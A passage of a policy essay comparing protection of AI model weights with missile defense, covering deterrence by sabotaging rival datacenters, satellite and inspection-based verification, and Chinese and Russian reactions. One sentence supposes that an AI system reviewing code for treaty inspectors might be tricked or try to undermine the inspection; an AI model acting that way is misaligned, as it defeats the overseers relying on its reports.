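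- Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips may be harder to attack together, because they differ in design and belong to several organizations.
- Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- *Against racing to AGI* expects better algorithms and hardware to make giant datacenters unnecessary eventually, so deterrence could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently. It adds that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces.

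The MIRI essay also describes tabletop exercises its author watched about the race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. The author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement. Even a state determined to race might choose less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to a recursion. It would also have to spend money on hardening that it could have spent on research.

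This last benefit is in tension with their advice that states avoid provocative hardening. If the threat works partly by making A spend money on protection, it encourages construction that could tempt B to attack before it is finished.

If sabotage only delays projects, one side's hardening puts its rival further behind. Suppose A leads B by 12 months and each loses 6 months of progress a year to the other's sabotage. Both advance by 6 months a year, so the gap stays at 12. If A hardens its project and loses only 2 months a year, it advances by 10 while B advances by 6, and A's lead grows to 16 months after a year.

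B has lost four months, about as much as it lost from better weight security in the earlier theft example. Hardening here resembles weight security more than missile defense, since B's missiles are as useful as before. The commenter who defends MAIM comes close to the same conclusion, saying that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. A few months could still matter enormously if A were about to use its lead to cancel B's deterrent.

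### A very large prize

Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that even successful sabotage would deter. They argue that A essentially loses its AI program whether it halts development or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

That objection would be strong if B demanded that A give up AI altogether, but under MAIM, B demands only that A give up the most threatening projects, such as a recursion. A could still sell ordinary AI services, which an attack on its datacenters might interrupt. So A risks something by continuing, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the prize.

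*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an enormous payoff from superintelligence could destabilize deterrence. In the earlier example, dominance was worth 100 to A and a failed bid cost it 60. If the cost of failure stays the same and the prize grows, sabotage has to be almost certain to work:

| Value of dominance to A | Success rate that sabotage must exceed to deter A |
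|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more formal comparison between a nuclear first strike and a race to AGI. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the attempt succeeds, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of trying. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, and the model sets the value of waiting at about zero. Striking first is worthwhile only if V is greater than:

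V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

A more destructive war makes this threshold higher. So does a secure retaliatory force, because it lowers the chance of a successful first strike.

The race to AGI differs in two ways. The paper assumes that if the leader succeeds, it will dominate whoever comes second, and that if the leader loses control of its AI, both suffer the disaster. If the risk of losing control is the same whoever leads, waiting doesn't protect a state from the damage D, so D drops out of the comparison and the threshold becomes roughly I ÷ π.

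With invented values of 10 for I, 0.5 for π and 1,000 for D, the threshold is 1,020 in the nuclear case and 20 in the race. Doubling the damage raises the nuclear threshold to 2,020 but leaves the race threshold at 20. On these assumptions, making AI more dangerous to everyone would not discourage anyone from racing.

MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing threat, but losing an AI project is a much smaller penalty than losing cities. B could also threaten to escalate to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The MIRI essay argues that B would probably have to, and that this would turn a fairly stable threat of denial into a far more dangerous threat of punishment.

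A large prize also makes deterrence fragile. Suppose that dominance is worth 1,000 to A and sabotage works 95% of the time:

0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 60 = −7

A is barely better off not trying. If modest hardening cuts sabotage's success rate to 90%, the bid becomes worth 46. When dominance was worth only 100, the same five-point cut, from 70% to 65%, would still have left the bid at −4. So even a minor measure such as better backup power could end a deterrent that was barely working, and B would have good reason to object.

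If the prize is worth 1,000 and sabotage works only 70% of the time, A will make the bid despite the threat. Since the threat wasn't restraining A, hardening doesn't remove any restraint. But B could still have stopped the project 70% of the time. If hardening cuts that to 20%, B loses most of its chance to defend itself. Hardening can therefore do harm even if MAIM doesn't deter.

### Escalation

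A may deter B from carrying out its threat to attack A's project. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that a leader who expects sabotage has a reason to reach superintelligence before the sabotage happens. He and his RAND colleagues foresaw each side watching the other's AI work with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

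Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack on poor information even then, and that MAIM could make such attacks less likely by having states discuss their limits, accept inspections and start with milder measures. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports them. It warns that both MAIM and an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear escalation, and does not claim that either is riskier.

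The reply is more convincing for some of MAIM's recommendations than for others. Talks and inspections could reduce misunderstandings whether or not anyone threatens sabotage. Leaving datacenters exposed, however, makes an attack more likely to succeed and therefore more tempting. Mazarr, who favors hardening, would pair it with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

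A could also protect its project with a threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, while hardening its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong agreement about limits. The commenter on their essay calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening."

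Hardening a datacenter adds little if B believes A would go to war over sabotage, because B has then already lost most of its ability to use sabotage. Hardening matters if B doubts the threat, because it works even if A is bluffing. However, A can make a threat overnight, while construction gives B time to attack the unfinished building before the protection is ready. The threat's disadvantage is that if B sabotages the datacenter anyway, A must either back down or start a much larger war.

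### Coercion and belief

Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defense rather than aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone else. They expect opinion to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

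Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable. The self-defense argument also works best if B knows that A is seeking dominance. If A is only protecting its companies, it will see B's threat as coercion and hardening as its right. B may then take the hardening as a sign of hostility, which recreates the security dilemma because each government believes it is defending itself.

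*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the key states already believe in it. State A has to expect sabotage, and it probably will only if it thinks State B sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination. But Mazarr reports that neither the United States nor China seems to think this way. American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese views describe experts who expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, fortifying an American datacenter would probably alarm Beijing less today than MAIM's supporters would predict.

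B might also believe too strongly in sabotage. In the earlier timing example, B attacked early because it expected hardening to cut sabotage's success rate from 70% to 20%. Suppose that sabotage would really work only 10% of the time even now. With the other numbers unchanged, B's true expected loss from attacking would be:

20 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 = 56

B would lose only 40 by leaving the project alone. Hardening would take almost nothing from B, yet B would still attack because it overestimates its ability to sabotage the project. A could try to correct this mistake by showing that the project is already hard to sabotage, but B might suspect a bluff, and a convincing demonstration could reveal weaknesses.

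### Security whatever rivals think

There is a case for keeping even the strongest states away from model weights whether or not MAIM works, because every theft of a dangerous model adds a holder that may fail to protect it. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing the model to terrorists or criminals. The chance of at least one loss a year is then 5% with one holder and about 19% with four. On this view, keeping the number of holders low is worth annoying a rival.

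IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US defense and intelligence agencies and other bodies agree on security guidelines for protecting weights from theft, then build a prototype in a government facility. It also wants Congress and federal agencies to help companies counter distillation by adversaries. It recommends keeping open the possibility of international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research, so it evidently doesn't see strong security as a substitute for talks.

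The argument from proliferation is stronger for SL3 and SL4 than for SL5. If A already keeps out every thief except one superpower, moving to SL5 reduces the number of holders from two to one and, with the same invented figures, cuts the yearly chance of a loss from about 10% to 5%. That may be worthwhile for a model that could help start a pandemic. But a superpower that steals such a model has its own reasons to guard it, and the smaller benefit has to be weighed against the risk of escalation that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

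In criticizing MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, partly because China could probably steal the weights and stay competitive. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar point. State-proof security would prevent that theft, so anyone who dismisses MAIM on these grounds can't also assume that B would stay calm if A achieved such security.

B would have less to fear if it could survive without theft or sabotage. Delaney argues that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even exotic attacks, such as tiny AI-guided drones blocking missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to develop more resilient AI projects and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

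If both countries did this, each could protect its AI projects without leaving the other defenseless. B could tolerate a fortified datacenter in A as long as it believed its own missiles would survive whatever the datacenter produced. But it would have to judge this before it knew what A's AI could do.

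## Can a developer stop theft yet stay open to sabotage and observation?

In the calculations that favored weight security, A could stop B from copying its model without making A's project harder to sabotage or observe. Whether a real developer could do this depends on the defenses it chooses, because some protect only the weights and others keep out every kind of intruder.

### What a rival wants access for

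B may want access to A's project to copy the model, to disrupt the work, or to see how far it has progressed. MAIM depends on the last two, because B must be able to recognize a dangerous project and damage it.

Security engineers sort threats by whether they violate confidentiality (only authorized people can read the data), integrity (nobody changes the data without permission), or availability (the system works when its owner needs it). Copying the weights violates confidentiality. Sabotage violates integrity if it quietly corrupts a model, and availability if it stops the computers from running.

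Observation and theft both breach confidentiality, so an ordinary security team will try to stop a spy from learning that A has started a large training run, just as it will try to stop a thief from taking the weights. But the weights of a large model fill a hard drive, and the spy only has to send out a sentence. A defense that limits how much data can leave can therefore stop the thief while barely affecting the spy.

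### A limit on outgoing data

The file of one trillion weights discussed earlier is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a link of 100 gigabits a second as typical at the edge of a datacenter. At that speed, the whole file could leave in under three minutes. The table compares this with two much lower limits on all data leaving the building.

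| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes of weights to leave | Time for 10 megabytes of documents to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 8 seconds |
| 100 kilobits a second | About 5 years | 13 minutes |

With a limit of 10 megabits a second, A's guards would have more than two weeks to notice the theft. With a limit of 100 kilobits a second, the model would be obsolete before the transfer finished. But neither limit would do much to protect a research plan or a set of test results, so B could still learn a good deal about A's progress. Neither would protect the power supply, the cooling or the chips.

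The limit also restricts how many customers the company can serve. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, or fragment of text, it sends. At 10 megabits a second, the building could send about 6,000 formatted tokens a second, enough for roughly 125 customers receiving 50 each. At 100 kilobits a second, it could serve one. The company could serve many more by sending out bare text and adding the formatting elsewhere, but a popular service would still need a looser limit. The tightest limits suit an unreleased model that only the company's own researchers use, which is probably also the model B would most like to steal.

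### Which measures separate

The next table extends the comparison to other defenses. Its ratings are based on how each measure works, not on practical tests.

| Measure | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on sabotage | Effect on observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Hinders strongly | None | Very little |
| Encryption of weights, including while chips use them | Hinders strongly | Makes it harder to alter the weights, but not to stop the project | Little, unless it also covers code and data |
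| Staff vetting | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Network isolation | Hinders strongly | Hinders cyberattacks, but not physical attacks | Hinders hackers, but not satellites |
| Supply chain checks | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Buried or defended sites | Little | Hinders physical attacks strongly | Hides the equipment, but not the construction |

A developer can protect its weights from theft while staying largely open to sabotage. Confidential computing makes weights harder to steal when chips decrypt them, by keeping the data inside protected hardware while the chips process it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this fourth among their most important priorities for AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights eighth. Neither would stop anyone from cutting off the electricity. But Gekker and colleagues would use confidential computing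 for code and training data as well as weights, and the more A protects this way, the less B can learn about what A is building.

Restricting access to the weights within the company can also guard against theft without preventing sabotage or observation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which limits access to employees who need it. An engineer who maintains the cooling system or a manager who knows the training schedule doesn't need access to the weights.

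Vetting employees to prevent theft also guards against sabotage and spying, because a disloyal employee could do any of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to relax legal limits on background checks and to tell companies about people who pose a high security risk. They oppose vetting strict enough to keep out a superpower's agents. They report that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these people out would send their skills abroad. It would also end many of the ordinary professional contacts through which the United States and China learn what the other is doing.

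Network isolation shuts out thieves, saboteurs and spies who arrive over a network, and A can't easily exclude only the thieves. Supply chain checks don't separate these threats either, since a compromised component might leak data or fail on command. The checks are also far from reliable. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Once the chips are in use, owners can't patch the kinds of tampering the survey covers.

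Unlike limiting outgoing data, burying a datacenter protects the equipment from missiles, but it does little to stop anyone from copying the weights over a network. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long as an ordinary build and could raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

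A could therefore protect its weights substantially with measures that leave B's other options open. But a developer trying to stop the strongest states would probably need the measures in nearly every row except the last, and the indiscriminate ones among them would start to affect B's ability to sabotage the project.

Some invented numbers suggest how much. Suppose that the 70% success rate used earlier comes from two independent methods, a cyberattack that works 50% of the time and a physical attack that works 40% of the time. The chance that at least one works is:

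1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

Limits on outgoing data leave this unchanged. If network isolation cuts the success rate of cyberattacks to 10%, the overall chance falls to:

1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46

Burying the site instead would cut the success rate of physical attacks to 10%, but leave B's overall chance of success at 55%. Doing both would cut that chance to 19%. In the timing example, B attacked early if it expected its later chance to be below 40%, so B would still wait if the developer took only one of these measures, but would attack early if the developer took both.

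The 46% is less reassuring than it looks because almost all of it comes from physical attack. Even if A isolates its network only to protect its weights, B may be tempted, as before, to use the quieter method while it still can.

A could try isolating its network while giving B a switch to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches," and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, asks for a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers." In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found some form of kill switch in four of the eight proposals for controlling AI that they compared. But a switch held by a rival raises problems that one held by a neutral inspector might not. A would have to trust B not to use it in a trade dispute, and B would have to trust that it would work when A had most reason to disconnect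 it.

### Counting radars

A rival can check on missile defense much more easily than on weight security. A national missile defense needs launchers and very large radars, and the radars take years to build. The United States and the Soviet Union each used their own satellites and other sensors ("national technical means") to check that the other kept to the ABM Treaty's limits on launchers and radars. The treaty prohibited both from interfering with these sensors or deliberately concealing things from them. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), arms control treaties from SALT I (the talks that produced the ABM Treaty) to New START have explicitly authorized such methods.

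The arrangement exposed at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted an enormous radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors. The Soviet Union said this one was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never gone into operation. Throughout the dispute, the United States knew that the radar existed and roughly what it could do.

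Satellites were less useful for checking the treaty's limits on what equipment could do. A photograph couldn't show whether a missile built to shoot down aircraft could also stop a warhead, and American officials argued for years about whether some Soviet missiles could.

Weight security consists mostly of settings in software and equipment, such as encryption, access rules and limits on outgoing data. A developer could improve all of them without changing anything visible from outside. B would therefore see nothing like a half-finished radar, so it would have no obvious date by which it had to act.

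B can at least look for the datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites that make no effort to hide and draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. These sites are recognizable because few other buildings of their size have such large cooling plants. Smaller sites look more like hospitals or hotels. The 10-megawatt figure depends on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognized every datacenter above that size in his sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

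Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters. This is probably true of large sites that nobody has tried to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and even a small part of those would be enough for a large hidden project.

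*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that countries might agree early not to put datacenters in bunkers or on submarines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether other countries could detect underwater sites, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train frontier models.

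These findings suggest that the physical part of a bargain would be easier to verify than the digital part. Governments could promise not to bury or defend their large datacenters, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting any digging. But satellite images wouldn't show whether a developer had exceeded a limit on weight security. Fortunately, the physical part is also the part most like missile defense.

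### Seeing progress

B can find a datacenter without knowing what is happening inside it. The Krasnoyarsk radar's size and direction were clues to its purpose, whereas a building full of chips looks much the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that this makes MAIM unstable. B might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a threatening one.

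He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, chips and datacenters are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can do more with the same equipment. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than American frontier models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread across many places. At least a dozen American developers are doing it, some at several sites. Fourth, a spy watching a rival's progress may be hard to distinguish from one stealing its secrets.

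Scher's research partly supports the first point. He cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to test the promising ones with more chips. B might therefore miss the invention of a new method but still notice when A starts to use it on a large scale. B can also count A's chips to estimate a rough limit on what A could attempt, though better algorithms keep raising that limit.

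The risk of a false alarm is greater than it may seem, because most large datacenters will be harmless. Suppose that A has 20 of them, one of which houses a threatening project. B's intelligence agencies correctly identify a threatening project 90% of the time, but they also raise the alarm about 10% of harmless sites. On average they will flag 0.9 threatening sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged site is really threatening is:

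0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.9) = 0.32

If better information reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, the same calculation would give 0.83. Both countries would benefit, because B would be less likely to start a crisis over a false alarm and A would be less likely to lose a datacenter that only runs a chatbot.

Arnold's last point matters most for weight security. An agent who reads the messages of A's researchers to find out when a training run will finish may also learn how they designed it. If A catches the agent, it can't be sure which information B wanted, and it could put little trust in a promise from B to use the information only for monitoring. A can tolerate satellites because they can't take what they photograph, but it has no similar reason to tolerate a hacker inside its network.

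Not all theft protection hides progress. A limit on outgoing data would still stop the hacker from removing the weights. It would do less to protect the design of the training run, because a written description is small. A would have to restrict more of its communications to protect its research methods, and B would then see less. Protecting the weights therefore affects stability differently from protecting the research behind them, though companies usually pursue both together.

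### The right level of security

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, asks whether security is bad because it restricts international visibility. The paper suggests that if states keep the peace by threatening sabotage, security should stop other actors from stealing the weights but may need to be weak enough for states to spy on each other. It leaves the right level of security open.

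The answer may depend on the scenario. Barnett and Scher also ask how developers could reach SL5 in a scenario where governments agree to halt dangerous AI development, because stolen weights would spread dangerous abilities and make the halt harder to coordinate. Strong security would support that agreement, but under mutual threats of sabotage it might hide the work that each side needs to watch.

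They describe the problem using breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Suppose country A would need nine months. Country B's spies need four months to notice, and B needs three more to respond, so B has two months to spare. If A improves its security and B's spies now need seven months, B takes ten months to respond and is a month too late. The better security makes the arrangement unstable, even though A's breakout time and B's ability to sabotage the project stay the same.

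B could try to respond faster, but that would leave less time to correct a false alarm. The countries could instead lengthen the breakout time by reducing their computing capacity. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling datacenters, much as countries destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They warn that this may not work once AI systems can automate AI research, because the breakout time could then be very short even with few chips.

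Weak security is a crude way to give B the visibility it needs. A can't leave a gap that lets B observe the project but not steal the weights, and other governments may get in through the same gap. B also can't be sure that it has seen everything. If A wants B to know that a project is harmless, it would do better to protect the weights and show B the relevant facts some other way.

### Inspections that keep secrets

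Inspectors could provide some of those facts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of datacenters as "currently deployable." Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and check for hidden equipment or unexplained power use. But inspections need many people and can't show what the chips do between visits.

The more demanding versions have precedent. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power, so it is weak evidence that governments would open their most valuable AI projects to a rival.

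It is hard to let inspectors learn whether a project is dangerous without teaching them how to build it. A human expert who understands the code well enough to judge it can't forget it afterward. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed having an AI system examine code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules. They called the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible."

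A year later it was still incomplete. Scher notes that programmers already use AI tools to review code for bugs and security flaws, and that developers could adapt some of these tools to look for violations of an agreement. But outside inspectors would need proof that every necessary review had taken place. They would also need to know that the reviewing system was competent, couldn't be tricked, and wasn't trying to undermine the inspection. Each side might also distrust a reviewer supplied by the other, with B suspecting A's of hiding something and A suspecting B's of spying.

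Cankaya and colleagues offer a way to avoid part of this problem. Their design would work in four steps:

1. Devices on every cable between a datacenter and the outside world record the data passing in and out.
2. The devices compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives the hashes but not the data, which the developer stores.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The developer sends this to a separate, secure facility.
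4. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computations, and tells the inspector whether they comply.

The developer can monitor the cable that carries the hashes, to confirm that nothing else is reaching the inspector. Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If the developer has misreported one record in every 1,000, the chance that 3,200 random checks will catch at least one of them is:

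1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 0.96

Under this design, if A agrees to inspections, some of the measures that protect its weights could also help B observe the project. Network isolation obstructs B's hackers, but it also means inspectors have fewer, more tightly controlled connections to monitor. The recording devices would make it harder to remove the results of undeclared work unnoticed.

The system had not been built as of June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had published a design and expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They left others to repeat the computations exactly and decide whether those computations comply with an agreement. Somebody would also have to guard the datacenter and the checking facility against hidden connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Brundage and colleagues are similarly cautious. The top level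 of their four-level scale for auditing AI developers includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, and they call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

No single verification method is likely to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out several layers, some on the chips, some outside them and some involving the developer's staff, so that one layer might catch what another misses. Staff could be especially useful in finding projects that a government hasn't declared. Scher suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, with rewards and offers of asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a comparable program for financial crimes and has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But vetting to exclude people who might leak secrets could also exclude potential whistleblowers,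 so an agreement would need to protect the channel before companies tightened their hiring.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared sites the weakest point in any agreement based on controlling chips. If inspectors can't find such sites, they monitor only the computing power that a country chooses to show them. Confidential inspection can show that a known datacenter is harmless, which would prevent many false alarms, but B would still need satellites and spies to look for undeclared ones.

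Unlike satellites, inspections also depend on A's continued consent. A could cooperate for years, then expel the inspectors and start a dangerous project behind weight security that now kept B out. The expulsion would at least be a warning to B, because a government with nothing to hide would have little reason to end an inspection system that protected its secrets.

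## How have rivals reacted to missile defense and to weight security?

Countries A and B have so far planned carefully, which real governments often don't. If weight security provokes rivals as missile defense does, there should be signs of it in what they say and build. Russia and China have objected to American missile defense in detail and in terms of nuclear war. China's recent objections about American AI mostly concern distillation and its own companies' access to markets. Even for missile defense, showing that rivals built more weapons in response is harder than critics often assume.

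### Did missile defense multiply the warheads?

The usual evidence is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decisions, the United States first deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978. In the familiar account, Americans saw the Soviet Union building an ABM system around Moscow and added warheads to overwhelm it, as McNamara expected the Soviet Union to do if the United States built a defense.

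John Foster, the Pentagon's head of defense research, answered "not entirely" when Senator Mansfield asked whether MIRV was a response to Moscow's missile defense system. He said planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and that splitting each missile's payload would cover the extra targets. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, told Congress that MIRV could not have been a response because the Pentagon was paying for the research before it knew about the Moscow system.

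Laird's point about timing is weaker than it sounds, because a country can react to a defense it only expects. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the US Air Force sped up its work on getting missiles past defenses in 1961, as new intelligence estimates of Soviet ABM came in. Laird also described MIRV differently in a 1985 essay, calling it, among other things, "a needed hedge against the ABM system the Soviets were deploying." Both statements can be true, since the reason for inventing a weapon may differ from the reason for deploying it.

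The physicist Richard Garwin thought McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built a large defense, while the military wanted them because more warheads can destroy more targets. *The Origin of MIRV* accepts this and adds that MIRVs helped McNamara in two budget fights. He could use them to argue that an American ABM system would be futile, since the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with MIRVs of its own, and to refuse the Joint Chiefs' requests for more missiles. So he may have cited Soviet defenses partly because that argument worked in Washington.

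Warhead additions did not slow after 1972, when the ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses to a token size. This is rough evidence that defenses were not the main reason for the additions. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts the American land-based force at about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, though it still had only a little over 1,000 missiles. *MIRV* (1976), a history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, opens with the question of why the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs when neither the United States nor China threatened it with extensive defenses.

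Michael Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) gives two main reasons why the United States went ahead with MIRVs. The Soviet arsenal was gaining 200 to 300 new missiles a year while the two governments negotiated, and the United States wanted to be able to destroy military targets. Krepon says the arms race "didn't skip a beat" when the treaty ruled out national defenses.

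This doesn't prove that missile defense was unimportant at the start. Once the United States had developed and tested MIRVs, it could find new reasons to keep them, and a cautious government might have kept them in case the treaty collapsed. Most likely, the prospect of Soviet defenses helped start the program and win support for it, but other motives would have been enough to sustain it. The best-known example of McNamara's action-reaction theory therefore only partly supports it.

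Whatever caused it, the increase was dangerous. *The Origin of MIRV* cites calculations that a 50-kiloton warhead with a typical miss of an eighth of a mile has about a 62% chance of destroying a fairly hard silo. If three such warheads have independent chances, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.38³ = 0.95

A missile with ten of these warheads could attack three silos and destroy, on average, about 2.8 of the missiles inside. In Schelling's examples, an attacker used up more missiles than it destroyed, but an attacker with MIRVs could use fewer. MIRVs therefore made striking first more attractive, although officials had defended them partly as a way to preserve retaliation. A rival that responds to weight security by buying chips or training its own models becomes a stronger competitor, but it doesn't gain a better way to disarm anyone unless the models provide one.

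### Golden Dome

Rivals have explained their objections to Golden Dome, the large American missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, much more openly. Russia and China called it "deeply destabilizing" that May in a joint statement on strategic stability (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2025). They said the plan rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, encouraged developing ways to destroy missiles before launch, and would put interceptors in orbit.

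In another passage, Russia and China accused some nuclear states, without naming the United States, of preparing to strike first and then use their defenses "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike." This closely matches the arithmetic of country A's interceptors. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reads the passage as alleging that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. The two governments also sent the statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which formally circulated it as *Communication from the Permanent Missions* (2025).

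A year later, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing and issued another statement, in which they called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability," according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026).

Governments have reasons to exaggerate such fears. Russia still has its own missile defense around Moscow, the successor to the one Kosygin defended as humane, and both Russia and China gain if American voters or allies turn against Golden Dome. China's nuclear buildup was well under way before Trump ordered the project, so it is not clear evidence of a reaction to it. But the two countries' complaint is specific and consistent, and it follows the logic American strategists used in the 1960s. They also made it while the shield was still mostly a plan.

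### What China has objected to in AI

The 2025 statement lists many grievances, including military alliances, weapons in space and American biological research. It mentions AI only once, in a call for more cooperation on its military uses.

The statement does object to using export controls to contain other countries technologically and economically. But a government could consistently resent export controls and accept weight security, because export controls stop it from buying goods that a company would otherwise sell it, such as advanced chips, while weight security stops it from taking something that was never for sale.

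China's main public dispute with the United States over copying AI models has been about distillation. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to the Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

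China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry says the United States is using its security agencies to protect individual companies' interests and keep a monopoly on computing power. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). In Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese academic Liu Wei raised a related objection,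 criticizing the treatment of commercial competition as a national security matter.

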